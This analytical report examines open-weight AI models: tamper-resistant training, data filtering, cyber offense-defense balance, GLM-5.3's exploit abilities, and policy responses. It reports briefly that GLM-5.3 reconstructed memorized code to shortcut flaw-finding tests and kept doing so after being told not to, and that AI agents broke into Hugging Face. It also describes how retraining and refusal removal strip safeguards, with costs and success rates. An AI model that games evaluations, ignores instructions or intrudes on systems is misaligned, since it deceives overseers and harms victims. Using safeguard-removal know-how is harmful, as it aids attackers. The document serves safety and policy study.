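The unprotected model scored 45.5 points above guessing. After the attacks, the RMU model was back to 88 per cent of that margin and the TAR model to only 22 per cent. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 12.6 points here, and by 10.6 on average across biology, chemistry and computer security. It was also less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model.

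Security should be measured by the most successful attack rather than the average, since an attacker who tries 26 methods will keep the one that worked best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against some attacks unlike those used in training.

TAR did worse in outside testing. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested it and a similar defence called RepNoise, mostly with the kinds of attacks that the inventors had claimed these defences could resist. Small changes to the tests made the defences much less effective, and sometimes repeating an attack with different random choices was enough. The original code for testing RepNoise had no randomness, so its inventors couldn't have seen how much the results varied. Qi and colleagues also found that methods meant to erase knowledge often leave it easy to recover,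 and that a model's WMDP score can be unrelated to whether the knowledge is gone, which casts some doubt on the low scores in the table.

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues discuss claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of retraining. A later version, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Casper and colleagues likewise put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps. Methods that withstand more retraining tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

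Newer work hasn't made this approach succeed. The title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states its finding. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards more easily without changing the weights. Researchers have at least become better at measuring how safeguards fail. *TamperTest* tracks a model's behavior throughout retraining, which can show whether a safeguard failed gradually or almost at once. Testing the model only before and after retraining would miss this difference.

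### Leaving the knowledge out

If developers remove dangerous material from the training data, they don't have to hide knowledge the model already has. To test how well this works, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents had fewer than two such terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then identify which of the rest were really dangerous. This took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model. For most of the training data, though, the researchers cautiously dropped every document the search had flagged, about 8 per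 cent of the total.

The filtered models scored much lower on the dangerous biology questions, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

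Retraining a model on harmless text can disable a safeguard that suppresses dangerous knowledge, but it can't supply dangerous knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. This soon disabled circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous topics. The models trained on filtered data knew no more about dangerous biology than before, because the articles contained none of it.

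They also tried teaching models false biology, reasoning that a wrong belief might be harder to correct than a gap in knowledge. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

The figure of 10,000 steps calls for some caution because it comes from attacks by the method's own inventors, as did TAR's figure of 5,000. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, which lets others check, and they say that different attacks would probably recover more. The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and tested only with multiple-choice questions. The same filter may not work on a model a hundred times larger.

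### Information supplied later

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the supplied text, so combining it with filtering helped, but no tested defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

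This matters more as models learn to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a model would contribute less when an attacker who can find the right paper could simply read it. But a novice may need help understanding the paper, and searching also takes knowledge. A virologist finds the right paper faster than a lawyer does, and models that know a field may likewise search it better than models that don't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

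For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A developer could leave dangerous biology out of the training data and connect the model to a restricted library only when a trusted virologist logs in. With open weights, nobody can restrict what a user connects to the model.

### Larger models and imperfect filters

No filter catches every dangerous document. Suppose a training set has 500 million documents, 50,000 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones leaves 500. If it removes 8 per cent of all documents, it removes 40 million, nearly all of them harmless.

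Whether 500 documents are enough to teach the dangerous skill depends on how efficiently the model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. It finds that filtering works better as models grow, but warns that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples that slip through or from a handful that a user supplies. It calls for tests on models above 7 billion parameters, a size that the leading open models far exceed.

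Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found one version of data filtering ineffective. They can't say exactly why other attempts did better, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Filtering has been tested in practice on Evo 2, a model that can predict how a DNA sequence continues and generate new ones. It learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). Its developers filtered out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants.

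*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether this omission lasts by retraining the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on sequences of the excluded kind. It then checked whether the model had improved at modelling such viruses in general, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting how harmful a virus would be. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Black and colleagues that also retrained DNA models to test this kind of safeguard.

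This omission is plausibly easier to reverse than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Evo 2 had already learned a great deal about how genes work from the organisms that remained in its data, so it had less left to learn. Leaving out a category of data also offers little protection if anyone can put it back, and the material for retraining is easier to get in this case. Biologists share virus sequences widely because doctors and vaccine makers need them, whereas it takes experts to assemble a good collection of text about dangerous laboratory work.

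The tests measured predictions about sequences, and a model that predicts well is still a long way from a working virus.

### Why computer security is harder to filter

Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering an entire scientific or engineering domain out of the training data can produce a durable safeguard, while filtering out a niche topic or a general tendency such as rudeness doesn't. Bengio and colleagues similarly write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors.

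O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn precise scientific facts only from the relatively few documents that contain them, but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere, because it doesn't depend on particular facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some bad behavior to avoid it.

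On this account, dangerous virology is fairly well suited to filtering because it is a small part of human knowledge and has a distinctive vocabulary. A developer can remove it from the training data, along with a wide margin of neighbouring material, and the model can still draft contracts and translate novels. The model would be less useful to virologists, but most users would not notice the difference.

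Hacking knowledge can't be cleanly separated from ordinary programming knowledge. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read a program, notice unintended behaviour, and write code that exploits it. A programmer needs the first two skills to repair the flaw, and writes code every day. The model learns these skills from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. If a developer removed all of this from the training data, the model couldn't program, and programming is one of the main reasons people want these models. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence in computer security as an unsolved problem for data filtering.

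Models also learn to program by practising, as GLM-5.3 did with its cyber tasks, and filtering documents would not have prevented this. Practice works well for programming because a computer shows immediately whether an attempt succeeded. A model can't practise growing viruses this way without a laboratory.

TAR's results for computer security look better than this suggests. After the attacks, the protected model answered only 28.6 per cent of the WMDP security questions correctly, close to guessing, and it lost less general knowledge than in biology. But the questions are multiple-choice, and a model could fail them and still be good at finding bugs.

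### What a developer can honestly claim

Qi and colleagues suggest rating safeguards the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A developer could likewise report that a team with specified skills, computing power and data spent six weeks trying to restore a model's dangerous ability and recovered no more than a stated share of it. The claim would cover only the attacks the team tried.

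The analogy understates the attacker's advantage. A fifteen-minute delay helps a bank because an alarm rings and the police come. Retraining a model at home sets off no alarm, so the safeguard alone has to hold until the attacker runs out of money or patience.

The computing needed for retraining costs little. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of retraining in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. If the cost rose in proportion to the model's size and the number of steps stayed the same, retraining a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $29,000. A lone amateur might not have that much, but a small organization could easily afford it. According to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with size, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

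Data may be the larger expense. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts, which are deliberately harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think that good material for restoring a dangerous ability might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. If so, filtering would be most effective against Amodei's "disturbed loner" and least effective against a government, which has its own experts.

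But somebody has to remove a model's safeguards only once. Tse and colleagues warn that a single altered version can spread to many users. People readily share such versions, as the many available copies of models with their refusals removed show. Fewer people have a reason to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and those who do it for legitimate research may be careful with the result, but a single careless person could still let the restored version spread.

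A safeguard also protects people only if attackers can't switch to an equally capable model without it, and at present they usually can. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing how its model behaved after hostile retraining, and no developer reported training a model to resist it. Some developers may have done more than they reported. But a developer that spends heavily on filtering gets little credit if users can't tell its model from an unfiltered one, and the filtering does little to hinder attackers if another company publishes the missing knowledge a month later.

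## Whether open models help attackers or defenders more in computer security

A developer that publishes a strong programming model also publishes the model's hacking skill, since nobody knows how to remove that skill and keep the programming ability. Attackers and defenders then get the same tool at the same time. Which side gains more depends on how many software flaws each can find and whether defenders fix the ones they find.

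### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more into a conflict. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. A system has a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs whatever he finds. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to be left with

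zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender are always equally good at finding them. If each finds 10, they will usually have only about one in common, so the attacker has nine that the defender has not repaired. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the defender has repaired most of what the attacker finds, and the attacker has only about nine. Better tools therefore help the attacker until both sides can find half of the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

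| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Left if they repair half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A small army can't cover a whole border, so an invader concentrates on the gaps. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to close the gaps.

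Nobody knows how many flaws the world's software contains, so it is unclear which row of the table describes it. Defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software, which suggests that earlier searchers were far from the bottom row. Programmers also keep adding flaws, which the simple model does not include, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

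The formula also helps answer who should have which model. Suppose defenders use a closed model that finds 50 flaws, while attackers can find only 10 on their own. The attackers are left with five. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers also find 50 and are left with 25. But if defenders have switched by then to a newer closed model that finds 90, attackers are again left with five. In this example, publishing a model does little harm as long as defenders stay well ahead, which they can do only if someone gives them access to the better model.

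One argument for giving attackers and defenders the same model is that they will probably find many of the same flaws when they run it on the same code. The formula assumes instead that they search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. If the overlap were complete and both sides searched equally hard, the attacker would have no zero-days. When people did the searching, the overlap seems to have been small. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, and a later RAND study supported him but did not settle the matter. Researchers could fairly cheaply measure the overlap between the flaws that two users of the same AI model find.

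### Machines that nobody updates

In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. This assumption fails for machines that rarely or never get updates, such as some hospital scanners, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't discuss these machines. In the last column of the table, defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, and the number of flaws an attacker can use never falls.

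More generally, suppose there are N flaws, each side finds *x* of them, and defenders repair a share *p* of the ones they find. The attacker can then use *x* − *px*²/N flaws. This number peaks at *x* = N/(2*p*). If *p* is below one half, the peak lies beyond N, so every improvement in the tools helps the attacker.

An industry commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to industrial systems and connected devices, such as old security cameras, door controls and building ventilation. Owners often don't know what they have installed and seldom patch it. Giving defenders a better model for finding flaws does little to protect such devices, and withholding weights only delays the problem. Protecting them requires replacing them or disconnecting them from the internet.

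Attackers can also break in with stolen passwords and deceptive emails. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy. He expects a model that criminals can run privately and use for many tasks at once to change that economy, with each person managing a team of hacking agents. If he is right, a count of zero-days measures only part of what attackers gain from an open model.

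### GLM-5.3 in the laboratory

The best test case so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026 after holding back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Z.ai said in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that it had used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of data.

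Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so in principle another organization with enough skill and computing power could have downloaded them and done similar training in private. Tests of a model on its release day therefore can't establish the most that people will eventually do with it.

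Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, all run in isolated environments where no real system was at risk. In the first, models tried to build complete exploits for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In the second, they tried to take full control of widely used open-source programs. The results below come from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

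| Model | Complete Chrome exploits | Full control of a program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 4% |
| GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 0% |

The difference between the top two models is too small to mean much. If the 410 attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. The second test had only 100 tasks, so chance could also explain the difference between 6 and 4 per cent. The difference between GLM-5.3's four successes and its predecessor's none would arise by chance about one time in eight, though the Japanese evaluation makes chance a less likely explanation for that improvement.

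Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. In one session, it found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another, the researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws. It built a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of work from the researchers. At Z.ai's prices, the model's work cost $20.40.

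That is the cost of one successful attempt by people who knew what to ask for. If only one attempt in eight had worked, as in the Chrome test, each success would have cost about $165, which is still very little. These sessions are good evidence that the model saves an expert time, but they don't establish what a beginner could do with it, because none took part.

The US government's CAISI had published its assessment on 17 September, judging GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but well below the current American frontier. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because Mythos Preview was more than five months old when Anthropic published them and closed models had improved in the meantime. Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind also fits CAISI's judgment. The gap may not matter to an attacker, though, if last winter's best model could break into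 the software his target runs.

### How the safeguards held up

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, while still trying to allow teaching, bug fixing and authorized security tests. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

Anthropic's researchers tried several ways around these refusals in simulated attacks. Fasano and colleagues report that these methods worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* cautions that the figures come from different conditions. Two methods, which worked 64 and 92 per cent of the time, used the model as Z.ai released it. The 100 per cent figure is for a copy whose refusals the researchers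 had weakened, so it does not show that the released model's safeguards always fail.

Making the altered copy took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost around $4,400. The copy refused only about 3, 2 and 12 per cent of harmful requests on three standard tests. Its science scores stayed the same, and its hacking ability fell by a few per cent at most on some of the tests. Outsiders can't alter Claude this way because they don't have its weights. This makes the comparison unequal, but it reflects a real difference between open and closed models.

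Some users wouldn't need to alter the model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave 13 simulated attacks to the officially released GLM-5.3, which refused none of them. CAISI found that the safeguards on the older GLM-5.2 also allowed help with developing exploits. Yet Tom's Hardware notes that the released GLM-5.3 refuses plainly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. Z.ai may simply have chosen looser limits for security work, which defenders would often welcome.

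### Criticism of the tests

Anthropic is preparing to go public, as Tom's Hardware points out, so a report that a free competitor is dangerous is in its commercial interest. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the measurements. The Japanese institute and Irregular ran their own tests and also found a marked increase in ability.

Tom's Hardware raises two further objections. It finds the altered copy unsurprising, because people already share many such models, often for legitimate simulated attacks. It also says that running one at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. The first objection is fair, but it doesn't make the altered copies any less useful to criminals. The second is weaker. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 an hour per processor, so if eight processors were enough to run the model, renting them for eight hours would cost about $128.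 A ransomware gang can afford that, although a hobbyist can't run such a model on a laptop.

Irregular's study found a more serious problem with the benchmarks. Its researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory and could compare it with the altered version. This sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached. A real flaw is usually part of the original code, so the model may have no clean version to remember, and scores on this kind of test could overstate how well it finds real flaws. Irregular has also seen closed models reconstruct original code in this way.

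In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code after the researchers told it not to. This may matter more than the test scores to a defender who wants to give a model access to their company's network.

Anthropic's exploit tests cover one stage of an intrusion, and success at that stage doesn't guarantee success at the rest. Irregular's simulated attacks came closer to what a criminal would have to do, because the model had to choose a way into a network, move between machines, recover from mistakes and extract the data. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once each, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. A single success doesn't show that the model can complete a scenario reliably.

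Claims about defence need the same scrutiny. In an example from noze, 759 raw crashes yielded nine confirmed zero-days, or about 1 in 84. Somebody has to sort through the other crashes, and free software maintainers often have no staff to do it. An attacker has less sorting to do because he can stop at the first flaw that works.

### Z.ai's case for small defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen report. The company wrote in its announcement, quoted by traeai, that the model's abilities "can help defenders identify weaknesses earlier" but also "create clear dual-use risks".

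Z.ai's main evidence for the benefit is the more than 2,400 flaws it says its models have found. Like the figure for Mythos Preview, this counts flaws found rather than fixed, and it covers work Z.ai did before releasing the weights. Companies can scan other people's software and report the flaws without the model being published, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing.

Z.ai doesn't seem to have answered Anthropic's report in public. It could reasonably reply that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems, which Fasano and colleagues themselves accept. The two companies disagree mainly about whether a small team should have to ask permission.

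Small teams choosing a model in August already had a good open option without GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found in separate evaluations that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. The relevant benefits and risks of releasing GLM-5.3 are therefore what it added for defenders and attackers beyond GLM-5.2.

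### The Hugging Face investigation

The clearest case of open models helping a defender is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face used open-weight models after closed models' guardrails blocked the work.

Someone investigating a break-in has to examine the intruder's code, work out what it did and trace its path through the network. A filter that checks only the request can misclassify this work as preparation for an attack. If the developer of a closed model tightens its filters to stop more criminals, it will usually stop more investigators too. The victim of an attack can't wait days for an appeal against a blocked request, because the intruder may still be in the network.

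Trusted access would probably have worked if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, since the company is well known in the industry and could easily have proved its identity. A company that has never applied and discovers a break-in on a Saturday night would be in a worse position.

Prior approval wouldn't have solved everything. The records of a break-in can contain passwords, customers' data and details of unfixed flaws, and eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that such material can't easily leave a company's internal systems. OpenAI, one of the leading closed developers, also owned the agents that had broken in. Hugging Face would have had good reason not to send OpenAI its evidence, though Hugging Face could have chosen another provider.

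Defenders can also lose access to a closed model. In June 2026 Washington blocked foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. A hospital in Brazil could have met every requirement and still lost its best tool overnight, while a downloaded model would have kept working.

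Hugging Face did this work before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so the investigation is better evidence that defenders need some capable model of their own than that they need the best one. It is a single case, and nobody has reported how much longer the work would have taken without a model.

Anyone who runs a model privately also has to control who has access, keep records and watch for misuse, as eWeek points out. Large companies can do this, but the small teams that Z.ai wants to help may find it difficult.

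### Attacks that have actually happened

The best-documented real attacks involve closed models. Saxe cites two that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In the first, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. In the second, a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used the same product against about 30 targets and got into a few. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also belonged to a closed developer, although no outside criminal was behind that attack.

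Open models have a shorter record. In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported malicious software in emails sent to government officials. The program used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write the commands it needed to collect documents. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably contributed little. The attackers also accessed the model through an online host, which could have blocked them, instead of running it on their own machines.

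A month later the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first ransomware run by an AI model, the open model gpt-oss-20b. The program turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had written for a study, and it had no victims.

No confirmed attack using GLM-5.3 seems to have become public between its release and early November 2026. This is only weakly reassuring, because developers have no records of what people do with their own copies of an open model. Investigators may find malicious code and never learn which model wrote it. The ten weeks since the release are also a short time for a victim to notice a break-in, investigate it and publish the results.

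If open models are helping attackers a great deal, exploits should still appear sooner after a fix is released, and more victims should lose data through flaws that already had a fix. Chmura already expected more such attacks in April, before GLM-5.3 existed. Security companies can count these attacks without knowing which models the attackers used, but the counts couldn't separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones.

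### How far this is from devastation

Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The most expensive cyberattack on record is probably NotPetya. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to shipping companies, drug makers and hospitals around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. World GDP is more than $110 trillion a year, so to reach the GDP threshold, attackers would have to do at least 5,500 times as much damage as NotPetya every year for over a decade.

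Victims of cyberattacks can also recover in ways that victims of a pandemic can't. NotPetya destroyed the data on tens of thousands of machines at the shipping company Maersk, but the company rebuilt its network in about ten days, partly because a power cut had kept one crucial server in Ghana offline during the attack. Once engineers understand an attack, they can block it at the same time on every machine that someone maintains. Attacks that disable hospital systems can kill people, and such deaths would become more common if attacks did, but they would be far below 15 per cent of the world's population.

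An attack that cut off electricity across several continents for months could come much closer to the threshold, since water, food and medicine all depend on electricity. Nothing in the tests of GLM-5.3 indicates that it could cause such a blackout. It can build exploits for a browser and sometimes cross a simulated company network, but a lasting blackout would require attackers to break into many different grids and damage equipment that takes a long time to replace. States are the most likely to manage that, and open weights add the least to their abilities because they have their own hackers and can train their own models or steal others.

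The evidence so far therefore suggests serious but recoverable harm, mostly to owners of old and neglected machines, and doesn't support calling GLM-5.3 a black ball. A more worrying possibility is that an open model that is good at breaking into networks could help someone steal the weights of a closed model that knows far more about biology. The thief would then have that model without any of its developer's controls.

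## What restricting open models would require

To stop every malicious use of a downloaded model, a government would have to watch what people do at home. It could also limit the chips used to train models, supervise the companies that publish or host them, or control the laboratory supplies that an attacker would still have to buy.

### Bostrom's panopticon

Bostrom's general answer to a Type-1 vulnerability is preventive policing that stops anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a scenario called "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover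 them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and people check the officers for abuse.

Such a surveillance system could police open models, because the authorities would see everything people typed or had on their screens. Bostrom calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Its mistakes might be harder to accept. If it watched eight billion people, 8,000 of them in the apocalyptic residual, and wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000, police would arrest about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every dangerous person. Bostrom expects strong public support for jailing people at this ratio after nuclear attacks have ruined a few major cities, but people who had seen no such attack would probably oppose it.

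Bostrom writes that his paper says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of surveillance and global governance, because they are already well known. He warns readers not to conclude that the objections are weak, and briefly mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a reason for more surveillance, and that this reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against surveillance.

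### The risk of tyranny

A government that could stop every plot to destroy a city could also stop every plot to remove the government. The philosopher Michael Huemer called his essay on this problem *The Case for Tyranny*. Bostrom himself quotes a passage by Julian Sanchez about cameras in people's homes that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone who ignored it came to power.

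States could try to avoid this by waiting until a particular danger appeared, but Bostrom replies that a surveillance system would take many years to build and states might have only hours or days of warning. He suggests that they could build the system early and leave most of it unused, though he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be a risk even if nobody intended to activate the rest.

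In reply to the worry about tyranny, Bostrom suggests that engineers could design the surveillance system to work only when several independent bodies agree, and to show officials only the information they need. These safeguards don't help if one party gains control of all the bodies. He also argues that a careful system built in a calm period might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This has some support from experience, since the United States passed a law widening its surveillance powers within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

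Whether to adopt surveillance depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose someone thinks that the hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true, that surveillance would prevent devastation if it is true, and that surveillance would raise the chance of lasting tyranny by 20 percentage points. Surveillance is then worthwhile only if devastation would be more than twice as bad as the tyranny.

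Surveillance in one country would also not be enough. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to prevent it, and other states could justifiably object if one refused in order to protect privacy. The policy might therefore require coercing free countries as well as watching individuals. No open model so far has created a danger that would justify this, and governments can try less drastic measures first.

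### Limiting computing power

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which can't be downloaded. The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. As The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains, sellers now need a licence to supply covered chips to any data center that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centers must also check who owns or controls their customers. Some operators that already serve such companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

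An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would take about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5, which needed an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, and more than ten years to train one that needed 10²⁶. But the work that weakened GLM-5.3's refusals took only 2,200 processor-hours, which 750 similar processors could complete in about three hours. The limit seriously hinders anyone training a leading model but hardly affects someone altering one that is already public.

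The rule may slow future open releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people close to the companies, who say that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, could slip into early 2027 or later. They also say that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These are forecasts, and the rule took effect only on 19 November.

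Developers have several ways around chip controls:

- They can rent elsewhere. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe.
- They can use Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether these can sustain long training runs.
- They can obtain banned chips. A White House official accused Moonshot of doing so for Kimi K3, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.
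- They can train more efficiently, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

Critics say chip controls mainly speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes. The controls also don't distinguish between dangerous and harmless models, and they hold back developers that would never publish their weights as much as those that would.

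### Supervising the developer's decision

Few companies can train a leading model, and most have known offices, staff and customers. A government could require them to test a model before publishing it, and to withhold the weights if it failed. Tech Policy Press rejects a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This requirement can constrain domestic companies that want to stay in business, but it doesn't reach foreign developers and can't stop a thief or employee from leaking the weights anonymously.

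An American law restricting open models might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Weights are harder to classify as speech because no person wrote them or can read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers their status unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

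### American policy

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the President, recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict them yet. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered only certain closed weights, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that excluding published weights left most open development uncontrolled. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in the November 2026 chip rule. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to publish them.

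The release of Kimi K3 put this policy under pressure. Parts of the administration then revived attempts at a de facto ban on foreign open models, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale and recommended defences. China's Ministry of Commerce disputes the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

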